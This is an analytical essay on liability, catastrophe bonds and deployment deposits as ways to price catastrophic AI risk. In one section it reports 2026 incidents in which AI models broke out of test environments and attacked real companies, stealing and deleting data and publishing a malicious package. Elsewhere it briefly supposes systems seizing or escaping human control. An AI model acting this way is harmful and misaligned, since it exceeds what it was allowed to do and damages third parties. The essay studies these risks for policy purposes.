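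Trout argues that Weil's use of punitive damages is unprecedented, may violate due process and would require a major change across all of tort law. Weil largely agrees that courts are unlikely to make the change. A statute could make the change for AI alone and would give developers notice, which might meet some of the Supreme Court's concerns about fairness. Weil also admits that legislatures almost never make it easier to sue. They have more often done the reverse. *Punitive Damages* counts nineteen states that have reduced punitive awards through caps and ratios since the 1980s.

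### A model bill for catastrophes that do happen

The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group concerned with extreme risks from technology, has drafted model legislation that would adopt Weil's strict liability for the largest accidents. *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) would make frontier developers strictly liable if a model killed at least 100 people, seriously injured at least 500, significantly disrupted critical infrastructure or did at least $1 billion of property damage. Harm could reach these thresholds in one event or over any 12 months.

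The bill would apply to general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Victims could sue individually or as a class, and state attorneys general could seek civil penalties. Businesses that only use a model would be exempt, and a developer could not pass the liability on to them by contract. A developer that published a model's weights, the numbers that let anyone run it, would remain liable for five years for foreseeable catastrophes.

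These thresholds would leave out many near misses. Unless the $100 million break-in disrupted critical infrastructure, its victims would still have to rely on existing law. A firm with $100 billion can lose at most $100 billion from a $1 trillion accident, under either strict liability or negligence. The bill would therefore do most to strengthen incentives to prevent accidents costing between $1 billion and $100 billion.

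### The break-ins of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Fortune (2026) confirmed that the escaped models also exploited a security gap in code that a customer was running on the cloud platform Modal Labs. Anthropic then reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude models had broken into three organisations during its own tests. It later found a fourth case.

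Anthropic had asked the models to break into fictional targets and told them they had no internet access, but a setup error had left them connected. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name resembled the fictional target's, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. Claude Mythos 5 published a package containing malicious code on PyPI, the main site for sharing Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database.

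The victims probably had to pay to investigate the attacks, replace credentials and restore data, and either developer could easily cover those costs. Estimating the larger risk is much harder, but Anthropic's reruns of the tests provide some of the evidence Weil wants. When Anthropic edited the record to make it clearer that the internet was real, Mythos 5 stopped attacking only when the evidence was unambiguous. A research model had stopped its attack after identifying its target as real, but it continued in most reruns. In a simulated version of one test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models.

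These results suggest how often a model would act recklessly in a similar situation, but not how likely it was to cause a trillion-dollar disaster. The models kept to their assigned task, worked alone and did not hide what they were doing. They also lacked the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its public products. Suppose the victims of one incident lost $5 million. If a jury put the chance of a $1 trillion disaster at one in 100,000, punitive damages would be $10 million, or twice the loss. At one in 1,000, they would be $1 billion, or 200 times the loss. The reruns cannot show which estimate is closer to the truth.

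Lawyers could also argue about the elasticity. Anthropic believes that properly disconnecting the tests from the internet would have prevented the incidents. This is cheap but would leave the model just as reckless elsewhere. Training the model to stop when it might be attacking real people could also reduce the larger risk. A developer's lawyers would emphasise disconnecting the tests, while the victims' lawyers would emphasise the training.

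Under current law, the victims would also have to show that people at the company were reckless. Anthropic's finding of "recklessness" concerns the model's behaviour. The lawsuit against OpenAI comes closer to the legal standard, because it alleges that OpenAI knew hundreds of agents were running without proper safeguards, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*.

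A nonprofit called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) brought that lawsuit in September. The suit relies on California's computer crime law and on a new state law that stops developers from arguing in their defense that the AI acted autonomously (Bot Mutiny, *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach*, 2026). It asks the court to prevent further hacking (Constantin, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*, 2026). OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". In November the state of California sued as well, and OpenAI complained of being singled out (Stanciuc, *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*, 2026).

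Federal law is less clear. In *AI Gone Rogue*, Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) ask whether a company could be liable under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act when an autonomous agent does the hacking.

The agents hacked a company, not LASST or the state. Weil's formula multiplies a plaintiff's own losses, so a plaintiff with no losses would receive no punitive damages. The hacked companies could use the formula, but only if they know about the attack. Two of the organisations that Claude broke into had not noticed until Anthropic contacted them, according to *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (Chan, 2026).

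### If no near miss comes first

Weil's clinical-trial award equals the expected cost of the catastrophe, so it gives the developer the full incentive only if a near miss is certain. If the chance of a near miss is 10%, the award must be ten times as large. Weil's formula makes this adjustment if CT is the payable harm that the developer could have expected beforehand. But Weil also suggests that juries estimate CT from the harm the system actually did, which would omit the adjustment.

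The adjustment works only while the firm can pay. The table returns to the firm with $100 billion and a 1% yearly chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe. It assumes that the $2 billion precaution halves the chance of both the catastrophe and the near miss:

| Yearly chance of a near miss | Punitive award needed | Amount the firm can pay | Yearly saving on awards from the precaution |
|---|---|---|---|
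| 50% | $20 billion | $20 billion | $5 billion |
| 10% | $100 billion | $100 billion | $5 billion |
| 5% | $200 billion | $100 billion | $2.5 billion |
| 2% | $500 billion | $100 billion | $1 billion |
| 1% | $1 trillion | $100 billion | $0.5 billion |

The firm also saves $0.5 billion a year because it is less likely to go bankrupt in the catastrophe itself. In total, the precaution is worth its cost if a near miss is at least three times as likely as the catastrophe. If the two are equally likely, near-miss damages reach the same limit as ordinary liability.

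Weil (2024), in *The limits of liability*, accepts that the scheme would not work for catastrophes that are unlikely to give any warning. But near misses do not have to happen for the scheme to work, because developers who expect to pay for them may take enough care to avoid them. Weil also gives reasons to expect some warning from a dangerous system. It might aim only to finish its current task and do nothing to avoid getting caught, or it might try to seize control and fail.

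Trout doubts that courts will find many small harms associated with uninsurable risks. The 2026 break-ins are some evidence against this, since they revealed dangerous behaviour while doing little harm. They are weaker evidence about a more capable system that waits when it can tell an attack would fail. The section on deposits also discusses a game-theoretic argument that small disasters will not slow companies in a race.

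### If developers suppress the near misses

A developer might find it cheaper to prevent small accidents than to make its systems safer. Suppose the firm installs a filter that cuts the yearly chance of a near miss from 10% to 5% but doesn't make a catastrophe less likely. Weil's formula should cancel the benefit to the firm by doubling the award from $100 billion to $200 billion. But the firm can pay only $100 billion, so its expected payment falls from $10 billion a year to $5 billion. The filter therefore saves the firm as much as the real precaution would.

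The formula would work better if near misses were common. If a firm cut the chance of one from 50% to 25%, the award would rise from $20 billion to $40 billion. The firm could pay that, so it would gain nothing from the cut. Weil considers the problem real but sees no strong reason to think that the cheapest ways of preventing small harms will usually leave the large risk unchanged.

A developer could also avoid looking for near misses. Anthropic found its fourth incident after checking records that its first search had missed, and then searched about 481 million more. If each discovery had exposed it to a $10 billion award, it would have had much less reason to search. Courts could raise awards to allow for incidents that stay hidden, but that would make hiding them even more profitable. Near-miss damages would therefore require that developers have a duty to report incidents and that outsiders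 have some way to check that they comply.

### Whether juries can estimate the risk

Experts disagree enormously about the chance of an AI catastrophe, and Trout expects courts' estimates to be improvised, inconsistent and based on only part of the available information. Weil replies that any safety policy relies on an estimate of the risk, even if nobody writes it down. A regulator has to make that estimate before anything has gone wrong and also know which precautions to require, whereas a jury has seen how the system failed and can hear experts from both sides.

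Weil adds that juries can be wrong as long as their errors balance out, because developers respond to the average award they expect. This holds only for awards that a developer can pay. Suppose the right award is $100 billion, and half of juries award nothing while the other half award $200 billion. The average award is correct, but a firm with $100 billion would pay an average of only $50 billion. Constitutional limits would also lower the average payment, because they reduce high awards without raising low ones.

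Trout's remaining criticism is that a developer might save more by spending on lawyers than on safety research. When a near miss is certain and the award is $10 billion, lawyers who halved it would save the firm $5 billion, as much as the $2 billion precaution would. The firm might well pay for both. But if its lawyers could cut any award by three-quarters, the precaution would save only $1.75 billion ($1.25 billion on awards and $0.5 billion from the lower risk of bankruptcy), so the firm would not buy it.

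Punitive damages also work only if courts can reach the defendant. A developer might move to a country with weaker liability laws and keep few assets where its victims live. Weil suggests treaties under which countries enforce each other's judgments, but doubts that the United States and China would agree to one. If a government took over the leading AI companies, it could refuse to let people sue, and officials might not care much about damages that taxpayers would pay. Trout would avoid relying on lawsuits by charging developers a fee for each training run, before any accident happens.

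## Catastrophe bonds for AI

Near-miss damages depend on a small accident happening first and on a court putting a price on it. Weil and Daniel Reti have also proposed that developers pay every year, even without an accident, so that money for victims would be set aside in advance. The idea comes from the catastrophe bond, which insurers and governments use to prepare for hurricanes and earthquakes. Investors who buy one earn a high rate of interest but lose some or all of their money if a defined disaster occurs.

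The main attraction of catastrophe bonds is the size of the capital markets. Existing insurers might offer a frontier developer a few hundred million dollars of catastrophe cover, while pension funds, hedge funds and other investors have far more to put at risk.

### How the money moves

Suppose a developer wants $100 million of cover for three years. As the bond's sponsor, it sets up a special-purpose company, a separate legal entity that exists only for this deal. Investors pay the company $100 million for its bonds, and the company holds the money as collateral in safe assets such as short-term government debt. Each year the developer pays a coupon, say $12 million, which the company passes on to the investors along with the interest the collateral earns. If the trigger does not occur during the three years, the investors get their $100 million back. If it does occur, the company releases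 some or all of the collateral to pay for the damage, and the investors lose that amount.

Investors in a catastrophe bond cannot default, because they put the money in an account before any disaster. The developer's bankruptcy would not empty the account either. But the bond needs a dollar in the account for every dollar of cover, whereas an insurer can promise more than it owns because most of its customers will not claim in the same year. Trout and colleagues say this is why catastrophe bonds are expensive. The bonds supply only about 0.5% of cyber cover.

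Nobody appears to have issued an AI catastrophe bond. The catastrophe bond market totaled $67.6 billion in late November 2026, according to *Catastrophe Bonds, ILS, Reinsurance, Risk Transfer*, from the trade publication Artemis. Sponsors completed 83 deals in the first half of the year, and the risks listed in Artemis' *Q2 2026 Catastrophe Bond & ILS Market Report* (2026) include storms, earthquakes, wildfires, cyberattacks, terrorism and healthcare costs, but not AI.

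Cyber catastrophe bonds are the most similar to catastrophe bonds for AI. Insurance Journal (2023) reported the first public sale, a $75 million bond for the insurer AXIS Capital. By the end of 2025, investors had $1.235 billion in such bonds, according to Artemis' *Novelty premium in cyber cat bonds has reduced*.

### Choosing the trigger

Reti and Weil (2026), in *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable*, consider three kinds of trigger for an AI bond:

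| Trigger | What releases the money | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Court award | A court orders the developer to pay damages | Victims and investors may wait years |
| Measured event | Somebody records an agreed fact, such as an AI system gaining access to resources above a set amount | The fact may be a poor guide to the damage |
| Industry-wide losses | Total losses attributed to AI pass a set amount | Careful developers share the cost of careless ones |

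Most catastrophe bonds pay according to the sponsor's own losses. Artemis found that these made up 81% by value of the bonds issued in the second quarter of 2026, while 15% used industry-wide losses and 3% used a measured event. An insurer can add up its hurricane claims fairly quickly, but an AI developer's losses would depend on lawsuits, and if the disaster closed the courts, nobody could release the collateral.

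A bond triggered by a measured event pays out faster, but somebody has to choose the threshold. Suppose a bond paid out when an AI system broke into a certain number of computers. In 2026, fifteen systems installed the malicious package that one of Anthropic's models had published. If the threshold had been ten, investors would have lost their money over an incident that probably did little damage, whereas they would have lost nothing if it had been a hundred. Victims also do not always notice a break-in, so the developer may control the evidence.

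A bond triggered by industry-wide losses avoids arguments about which company was responsible, but it weakens each company's reason to be careful. Suppose five developers each have a 0.4% yearly chance of triggering a shared bond, and they split its $50 million coupon equally. If one of them halves its own risk, the total risk falls from 2% to 1.8%, and the coupon falls from $50 million to $45 million if it is proportional to the risk. The careful developer's share of that saving is $1 million. It would have saved $5 million if it had its own bond with a $10 million coupon.

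Reti and Weil suggest combining triggers. A measured technical failure could move the collateral into escrow, and a court could later confirm who should receive it. Investors' money would be tied up throughout the case, and victims would still have to wait, but nobody could spend the collateral on anything else.

A developer could also write its own trigger and leave investors to judge it. Investors would demand a higher coupon if the wording was too vague for them to tell when they would lose their money, and accept a lower one if it was narrow. A bond that paid out only if an AI system destroyed three named power stations on the same day would be very cheap for the developer but almost useless to victims. Developers and investors would both be content with such a bond, so a regulator that required AI bonds would have to set a minimum for what they cover.

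### The pandemic bonds of 2017

In June 2017 the World Bank (2017) sold the first pandemic bonds, which were meant to send money quickly to poor countries facing an outbreak. The bonds raised $320 million, and similar contracts with insurers, called swaps, added $105 million. Investors in the riskier class earned 11.1 percentage points above a standard bank lending rate, and those in the safer class earned 6.5 points above it.

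The triggers were strict. For a coronavirus, the World Bank's *Fact Sheet* (2020) lists conditions that included:

- at least 12 weeks since the outbreak began
- at least 250 deaths in the countries that borrow from the bank
- at least 20 deaths in each of two or more countries
- exponential growth in cases, as confirmed by an independent modelling firm

COVID-19 met all of them, but the money took a long time to arrive:

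| Date in 2020 | What happened |
|---|---|
| March 31 | Cases first met the growth condition |
| April 16 | The modelling firm's report confirmed that the outbreak had met every condition |
| April 24 | $63.3 million arrived from the swaps |
| April 27 | The fund's steering body divided $195.84 million among 64 countries |
| May 15 | $132.5 million arrived from the bonds |
| September 30 | The countries had received all of the money |

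The World Bank's *Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility* gives the dates on which the money arrived and says the fund was meant to help stop outbreaks from becoming pandemics. A fund whose trigger required 12 weeks and 250 deaths could hardly do that. GlobalCapital's *World Bank pandemic bond should be the prototype, not the end* blames the complicated conditions for the delay and for the bonds' failure to pay out for Ebola in 2019. It adds that by mid-April the virus was well advanced in many of the countries the bonds were supposed to help. The bank replies that the world's poorest countries had only 0.62% of the recorded cases when the trigger was met, but this is a weak defence because many of those countries could test very few people.

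The bonds did better as a source of money. Donors had paid $107.2 million in premiums, and Conor Meenan of the Centre for Disaster Protection points out in *The future of pandemic financing* that the payout was larger than all the public money that had gone into the fund. As the terms required, investors lost all of their principal in the riskier class and a sixth of it in the safer class. The title of a blog post from the Center for Global Development, *A Good Idea Executed Badly*, sums up a common view. The bank did not renew the bonds when they matured in July 2020.

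### Two hurricanes in Jamaica

Jamaica's bond had a much simpler trigger. The World Bank issued it in 2024 to give the country $150 million of cover for four hurricane seasons, and World Bank (2024) reported that 15 investors bought it. The terms divided Jamaica and the surrounding sea into 19 boxes, each with a threshold for the air pressure at a storm's centre, which is generally lower in stronger storms. If a storm crossed a box with its pressure below the threshold, Jamaica would receive between 30% and 100% of the money.

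Hurricane Beryl arrived that July, and the government declared the whole island a disaster area (Fortune, *Hurricane Beryl didn’t trigger a catastrophe bond*, 2024). Beryl crossed six of the boxes, but its pressure was too high in all of them, so the investors lost nothing (Insurance Journal, 2024). In *Hurricane Beryl*, Meenan puts the damage and losses at 1.1% of Jamaica's GDP and says the country narrowly missed a payment of $45 million. Other parts of Jamaica's disaster plan did pay. The country had bought the bond for rare, extreme storms, and used loans, savings and other insurance for lesser ones.

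Hurricane Melissa struck Jamaica in October 2025 and did $8.8 billion of physical damage, equal to 41% of the country's GDP, the World Bank (2025) estimated. Nine days after landfall, the calculation agent for Jamaica's catastrophe bond confirmed a full payout of $150 million, which covered 1.7% of the damage (World Bank 2025). The payout did not deter investors. The World Bank's *Third Catastrophe Bond for Jamaica* (2026) reports that 25 of them bought a $200 million replacement in May 2026, and that strong demand had allowed the bank to increase its size.

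Jamaica's trigger worked because a government weather agency publishes the pressure of every hurricane, modellers have a long record of past storms, and the Jamaican government cannot change the weather. For an AI bond, no agency measures how close an AI system is to causing a disaster, there are no past AI catastrophes to study, and the sponsor's behaviour affects the risk. Because the sponsor can affect the risk, an AI bond might make the disaster less likely, which a hurricane bond cannot do.

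### What Reti and Weil propose

Under Reti and Weil's plan, frontier developers would sponsor bonds that cover a specific set of large AI disasters. Developers might do so voluntarily to protect themselves from huge claims, or a regulator could require a minimum amount of cover as a condition of their licence.

Reti and Weil assume that investors would expect to lose 2% of the collateral in an average year. They multiply this by four to six, because investors want extra compensation for a risk that nobody understands well, and add the 2% itself. The coupon is therefore

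2% + (4 to 6) × 2% = 10% to 14%

of the collateral each year. They think a large developer might plausibly pay about $10 million a year. Five developers would pay $50 million, which at those rates would support roughly $350 million to $500 million of collateral. With regulation and growing confidence, they say, the market could reach $3 billion to $5 billion within years.

The coupon would be five to seven times the expected loss. Reti and Weil cite a range of about two to five for past catastrophe bonds, with the higher figures for new or poorly understood risks. Their price is above that range but close to what cyber bonds pay:

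| Bond | Coupon divided by expected yearly loss |
|---|---|
| Average for the second quarter of 2026 | 2.3 |
| Jamaica's 2026 bond | 2.7 |
| The insurer Beazley's latest cyber bonds | 5.1 to 8.5 |
| Reti and Weil's AI bonds | 5 to 7 |
| Beazley's cyber bonds of 2024 | 10.5 to 11.3 |

If the first AI bonds cost as much as Beazley's did in 2024, the coupon would be 21% to 23%, and $50 million would cover the coupon on only about $220 million to $240 million of collateral.

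Even at Reti and Weil's price, developers would pay $50 million a year for cover expected to pay out $7 million to $10 million. Jamaica accepts a smaller markup because a major hurricane can overwhelm its budget, but Anthropic could easily pay a $500 million claim from its own cash. The largest developers would therefore have little reason to buy this cover unless the law required it. A smaller developer might have more reason to buy it, but would find the coupon harder to afford.

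Reti and Weil argue that a failed sale would also be useful, because it would signal that the risk of catastrophe was higher than developers or regulators had assumed. But it could equally mean that investors did not understand the bond. Investors' understanding seems to affect the price of cyber bonds a great deal. Artemis reports that the rating agency AM Best thinks the recent fall in that price may owe more to sponsors' openness about their models and exposure than to investors getting used to a new product. A developer might similarly pay less for AI bonds if it disclosed more about its systems, even if those systems were no safer.

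### A safety score that sets the price

Reti and Weil want each developer's coupon to have two parts, a base rate and a surcharge that depends on its safety practices. An independent body would set the surcharge using a Catastrophic Risk Index. Like a credit rating, the index would reduce a complicated assessment to a score that investors could use. It could draw on the work of organisations that already test AI systems for dangerous abilities, such as METR, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute. Developers would have to publish information about their risks and submit to outside audits.

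Reti has a commercial interest in this idea, as co-founder and chief executive of Exona Lab, a start-up that measures AI risk (AI Frontiers, *Daniel Reti*). A market in AI catastrophe bonds would need a lot of this measurement. This doesn't make the argument wrong, but it is a reason to want independent evidence that anyone can produce a reliable score.

Credit ratings are a mixed precedent for an AI index. The company that issues a bond usually pays for its rating, which gives the agency a reason to be generous. An AI index could reduce this problem by assigning auditors to developers at random and barring the auditors from selling them other services. The index would still have to predict events that have never happened. Insurers that rely on questionnaires and revenue have struggled to tell careful customers from careless ones, and an index built from tests would improve on this only if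 developers with good test results were less likely to cause a disaster.

The score would also have to change quickly. A catastrophe bond typically lasts several years, while Trout and colleagues say that the length of the tasks AI agents can complete alone is doubling roughly every four months. If that continued, the tasks would be 512 times as long by the end of a three-year bond. A coupon fixed at the start would not reflect the risk from models the developer released later, so the plan needs the floating surcharge.

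### How much care the coupon can buy

A catastrophe bond protects the developer as well as the victims. Suppose a developer's bond has $1 billion of collateral, and the developer causes an $800 million accident that meets the trigger. Investors pay the full $800 million, which the developer would otherwise have risked losing. The coupon is then the developer's only financial reason to prevent the damage that the bond covers. If the coupon does not depend on how careful the developer is, the bond creates moral hazard.

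The position is different for an accident that would bankrupt the developer anyway. The firm in the first section, with $100 billion to lose, would lose all of it in a $1 trillion accident whether or not it had sponsored a bond. The bond therefore takes nothing away from the $0.5 billion a year that the firm saves by taking its $2 billion precaution, and the coupon adds something. Suppose the coupon is six times the expected loss and investors can see that the precaution has halved the firm's 1% yearly risk. The coupon then falls from 6% to 3% of the collateral:

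| Collateral for this firm | Yearly saving on the coupon | Total yearly saving |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million (a fifth of $500 million) | $3 million | $503 million |
| $1 billion (a fifth of $5 billion) | $30 million | $530 million |
| $50 billion | $1.5 billion | $2 billion |

The developer would need a $50 billion bond to make the precaution worth its cost. That bond would equal about three-quarters of the catastrophe bond market, and five such developers would need $250 billion in bonds.

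These figures are too favorable to the bond, because investors usually demand a higher multiple of the expected loss when a disaster is less likely. In the second quarter of 2026, some bonds with an expected loss below 1% paid more than ten times that loss. If the multiple rose from six to ten when the firm halved its risk, the coupon would fall only from 6% to 5%, and the firm would need a $150 billion bond.

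The first bonds that Reti and Weil expect would have much less influence. A $10 million coupon is less than three hours of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. A developer that cut its coupon from 14% to 10% on $100 million of collateral would save $4 million a year. That could pay for cheap improvements, such as better monitoring of tests, but would not persuade anyone to delay an important model.

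Investors also have no financial reason to care how bad a disaster is once it has used up the collateral. Investors in a $500 million bond would lose the full $500 million in a $1 trillion disaster, and they would lose the same amount in a $16 trillion one, which is about what COVID-19 cost the United States. Even a $5 billion bond would cover only 0.5% of the smaller disaster. The coupon can therefore reward a developer for making a disaster less likely, but not for keeping a $1 trillion disaster from becoming a $16 trillion one. Nuclear insurers have a similarly limited interest in how far an accident's damage exceeds their policy limits.

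### If the markets fall too

Investors like hurricane bonds partly because a hurricane in Florida usually has little effect on their other investments, whereas an AI catastrophe probably would affect them. Trout and colleagues cite an estimate that the leading AI-related companies have produced about three-quarters of the returns on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, since ChatGPT's launch. A disaster that triggered the bond might also make those shares collapse, so investors would want a higher coupon for the risk of losing money on both at once.

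Reti and Weil suggest that investors could protect themselves by betting against technology shares. An investor with $10 million in AI bonds might bet against $20 million of AI shares. If a disaster wiped out the bonds and halved the share price, the $10 million gain on the bet would make up the loss. But few investors would want this protection during a boom. If the shares rose by half and there was no disaster, the investor would lose $10 million on the bet and earn only $1 million to $1.4 million from a year's coupon.

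A crash in share prices would harm victims less than under Friedman's scheme because, unlike the rivals' money, the collateral behind a bond is already in safe assets. But developers could have trouble issuing new bonds after a catastrophe. Jamaica found buyers seven months after Hurricane Melissa because one hurricane gives investors little reason to change their estimate of the chance of another. A first AI catastrophe could change everyone's estimate of the risk, and investors might refuse to buy at any price developers could pay.

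### Why investors ignore extinction

An investor who buys a bond wants to do at least as well as with safe government debt. Let r be what a dollar of government debt pays back after a year, R what a dollar of the AI bond pays back if nothing happens, p the chance of a disaster that wipes out the collateral but leaves the economy working, and q the chance of human extinction. For an investor who cares only about the average return, the bond is just worth buying when

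(1 − q) × (1 − p) × R = (1 − q) × r

The chance of extinction appears on both sides and cancels, leaving R = r / (1 − p). If government debt pays 4% and p is 2%, the bond must pay about 6.1%, whether the chance of extinction is zero or 10%. Investors who dislike risk would demand more than 6.1%, but not because of extinction, which would make government debt as worthless to them as the bond. Much the same is true of a disaster after which money buys very little.

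A reader of Reti and Weil's article objected that in the catastrophes people worry about most, there would be "no courts, no measurement, no industry". This is a good objection to relying on the bond to compensate victims, but the bond could still influence the developer, who pays the coupon while courts and markets still exist. Reti and Weil answer that the safety practices that lower the coupon would also reduce the chance of the worst outcomes, including extinction.

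Some safety practices may reduce both the risk of a catastrophe that a bond could cover and the risk of one too large to pay for. For example, protecting a model from theft makes it harder for terrorists to use it to kill a thousand people or a billion. But a developer trying to reduce the coupon it pays would choose the cheapest way to lower the chance of a payout. If the bond covered damage to power grids, the developer might forbid its models to work on power grids, which would do little to stop a system that was trying to escape human control. Nobody has measured how far the two risks overlap.

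The index could count extinction risk even though investors ignore it, but the developer might recover most of the extra charge when it sells the bond. Suppose investors want a 10% coupon and the index raises it to 14% because a developer's systems look hard to control. Investors would then pay about $103.6 million for a one-year bond with $100 million of principal. The developer would collect the extra $3.6 million at the start, which would offset most of the surcharge. A surcharge that rose during the life of the bond would cost the developer more, because investors would already have bought the bond. For the developer to bear a fixed surcharge, the money would have to go to somebody other than the investors.

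Trout and colleagues see catastrophe bonds as a possible layer of cover for extreme AI risks, but conclude that they "cannot substitute for the machinery of standard setting, underwriting, and auditing". They doubt that the bond market would reveal much about the danger, because developers know far more about their systems than investors do and somebody has to assess the risk before the bond can be sold. Reti and Weil concede much of this point by proposing an index that relies on auditors' safety scores. If auditors could produce a reliable score, a regulator could use it directly to set fees or decide which systems a developer may release. Unlike a score alone, the bond would also provide up to $500 million for the victims of a disaster, provided the courts and banks survived it.

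## Deposits lost when a system is deployed without a safety certificate

A catastrophe bond pays out after a disaster, but the finance scholar David Tan proposes that developers lose money earlier, when they deploy a powerful AI system without a safety certificate. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, bases the proposal on a model of two rivals racing to deploy artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do all the intellectual work people do. In the model, the size of the disaster they risk doesn't affect how hard the rivals race, even if it would kill them too. Tan first circulated the model in December 2025 and revised it in May 2026.

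### Why a shared disaster does not slow the race

Each rival can deploy first (lead) or let the other deploy first (follow). Five quantities determine which is better:

- V is the prize, the value of a system that works safely.
- I is the cost of deploying it.
- π is the probability that it is safe.
- D is the loss that each rival suffers if it is not safe.
- S is the share of the prize that goes to the follower.

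On average, the leader gets

(1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

and the follower gets

SπV − (1 − π)D

The follower pays nothing to deploy, but an unsafe system ruins it as surely as it ruins the leader. A rival will want to lead if leading pays more than following. To find where that begins, set the two expressions equal. The term (1 − π)D is on both sides, so it cancels and leaves

V = I / ((1 − 2S)π)

Once the prize is worth more than this, both rivals rush to deploy. D has no effect on the threshold.

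Suppose deployment costs $10 billion and the system has a 90% chance of being safe. If it is safe, the leader wins a prize and the follower gets nothing. If it is unsafe, each rival loses $200 billion. The rivals will race for any prize above $11.1 billion. If the prize is $20 billion, the leader loses $12 billion on average and the follower loses $20 billion. Both would be better off if nobody deployed, but leading is still $8 billion better than following. If an unsafe system cost each rival $2 trillion instead, the leader would lose $192 billion on average and the follower $200 billion, so the difference would still be $8 billion.

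D can include the developers' own deaths. Fear of dying gives them a strong reason to want nobody to deploy, but no reason to let a rival deploy first, because the rival's system would be just as likely to kill them.

Tan explains in *Nuclear fallacy*, a shorter version of the argument published by the Lowy Institute, that nuclear deterrence works differently. A country that does not launch its missiles can expect to survive, so the threat of retaliation gives it a reason to hold back. In Tan's model, not deploying protects nobody, because the other side deploys anyway.

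Tan compares the racing threshold with two others. The leader gains on average only if the prize exceeds (I + (1 − π)D) / ((1 − S)π), which is $33.3 billion in the example. Tan calls the range between $11.1 billion and $33.3 billion the "suicide region", because rivals deploy there even though they expect to lose by it. A planner who cared about both rivals would count the ruin twice and wait until the prize exceeded (I + 2(1 − π)D) / π, or $55.6 billion. A larger disaster raises both of these thresholds but not the one at which rivals deploy (all figures in billions of dollars):

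| Loss to each rival from an unsafe system | Rivals deploy if the prize exceeds | Leader gains on average if it exceeds | The two together gain if it exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 11.1 | 16.7 | 22.2 |
| 200 | 11.1 | 33.3 | 55.6 |
| 1,000 | 11.1 | 122.2 | 233.3 |

### How large the deposit has to be

Tan proposes giving the leader something to lose that the follower would keep. Before deploying a system, a developer would have to hand capital to an independent custodian, through an escrow account or a structure like a catastrophe bond. If it then deployed without a safety certificate from an independent body, it would forfeit the money, whether or not disaster followed. Tan wants the forfeiture to be triggered before any disaster because nobody could collect the money after an extinction.

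To work out the size of the deposit, K, Tan subtracts (1 − π)K from the leader's payoff. Only the leader can lose this money, so it does not cancel. With S at zero, the rivals now deploy when the prize exceeds

(I + (1 − π)K) / π

This equals the planner's threshold when the deposit, K, is 2D. The leader already bears its own ruin, but that loss cancels out, so the deposit has to equal both rivals' losses, which would be $400 billion in the example.

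The equation does not match the rule. Multiplying the deposit by (1 − π) means that the developer loses it only if the system proves unsafe. Under the rule that Tan describes, a developer without a certificate loses the whole deposit for certain. The amount to subtract is then K, the threshold becomes (I + K) / π, and the deposit that brings it up to the planner's level is

K = 2(1 − π)D

In the example, that is a tenth of $400 billion, or $40 billion.

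A deposit that is lost for deploying without a certificate can be small enough for a developer to post, while one lost only after an accident could be too large for anybody. For the first section's accident, which has a 1% chance of doing $1 trillion of harm, a deposit lost only after the accident would have to be $1 trillion. One lost for lacking a certificate could be $10 billion, the same as the expected harm. Anthropic has enough cash for a deposit of $40 billion but not for one of $400 billion.

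Tan accepts that no company or state could post twice the cost of global ruin (2D). The proposal therefore treats 2D as a target for disasters that people would survive, and Tan argues that a smaller deposit would still help. Taking the deposit when a developer lacks a certificate makes the required sum more manageable, but the sum needed to cover extinction would still be too large to post unless extinction were very unlikely. At $10 million per life, a $100 billion deposit would match the expected loss of eight billion lives only if the chance of extinction were about 1 in 800,000.

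The planner in the model also ignores everybody except the two rivals. If an unsafe system would cost the rest of the world another $600 billion, the deposit would have to rise from $40 billion to $100 billion.

Making the loss of the deposit certain also helps because the threat of losing money in an extinction deters nobody. If half of all unsafe systems caused extinction, a deposit lost only after an unsafe outcome would have to double, to $800 billion, to have the same effect. Tan replies that developers cannot tell how likely extinction is compared with lesser disasters, so they cannot safely ignore either. That may be true, but people who cannot put a number on a risk sometimes ignore it. If the developer loses its deposit on the day it deploys, the deterrent does not depend on how it thinks about extinction.

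### A fine paid in advance

The deposit is in effect a prepaid fine. Like a Texas oil bond, it is forfeited for breaking a rule, in this case by deploying without a certificate. Requiring a certificate makes people safer only if certified systems are safer. Suppose nine in ten systems are safe, and the certifier passes all of those. If it catches 80% of the unsafe ones, a certified system has a 97.8% chance of being safe. If it catches only 20%, the chance is 91.8%, compared with 90% before the test. Developers of certified systems forfeit nothing, so they continue to race each other. With the weaker test, two rivals would each deploy for any prize above $10.9 billion, although together they would gain only if the prize exceeded $46.4 billion.

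Tan recognises that the deposit depends on reliable certification and recommends independent safety audits, monitoring of developers' computing hardware, and requirements that people be able to interpret what a system is doing. None of these measures would establish how safe a system must be to earn a certificate. The deposit would also make a certificate worth $40 billion to a developer that lacked one, giving it a strong reason to pressure the certifier or look for a more lenient one.

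The regulator would also have to define deployment. The AI systems that broke into other companies in 2026 did so during tests. A rule that applied only to released products would not have covered them, and it would not cover a developer that kept its best system for its own use.

Tan is not entirely clear about when the developer gets its money back. If a certificate is enough, the refund is simple. But Tan also says the custodian holds the capital until somebody can establish that the deployment is safe. That could take years, and it would raise the same problem as refunding an assurance bond. A $40 billion deposit that earned three percentage points less than the developer's other investments would cost the developer $1.2 billion a year.

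Other proposals would use deposits for the everyday work of AI agents. Under *Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, 2026), an agent's fee would stay in escrow until someone had checked its work, and its provider might have to post collateral if the job involved handling a customer's money. *Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026) would make the company that deploys an agent forfeit a bond after verified harm, but it excludes catastrophic or irreversible harm.

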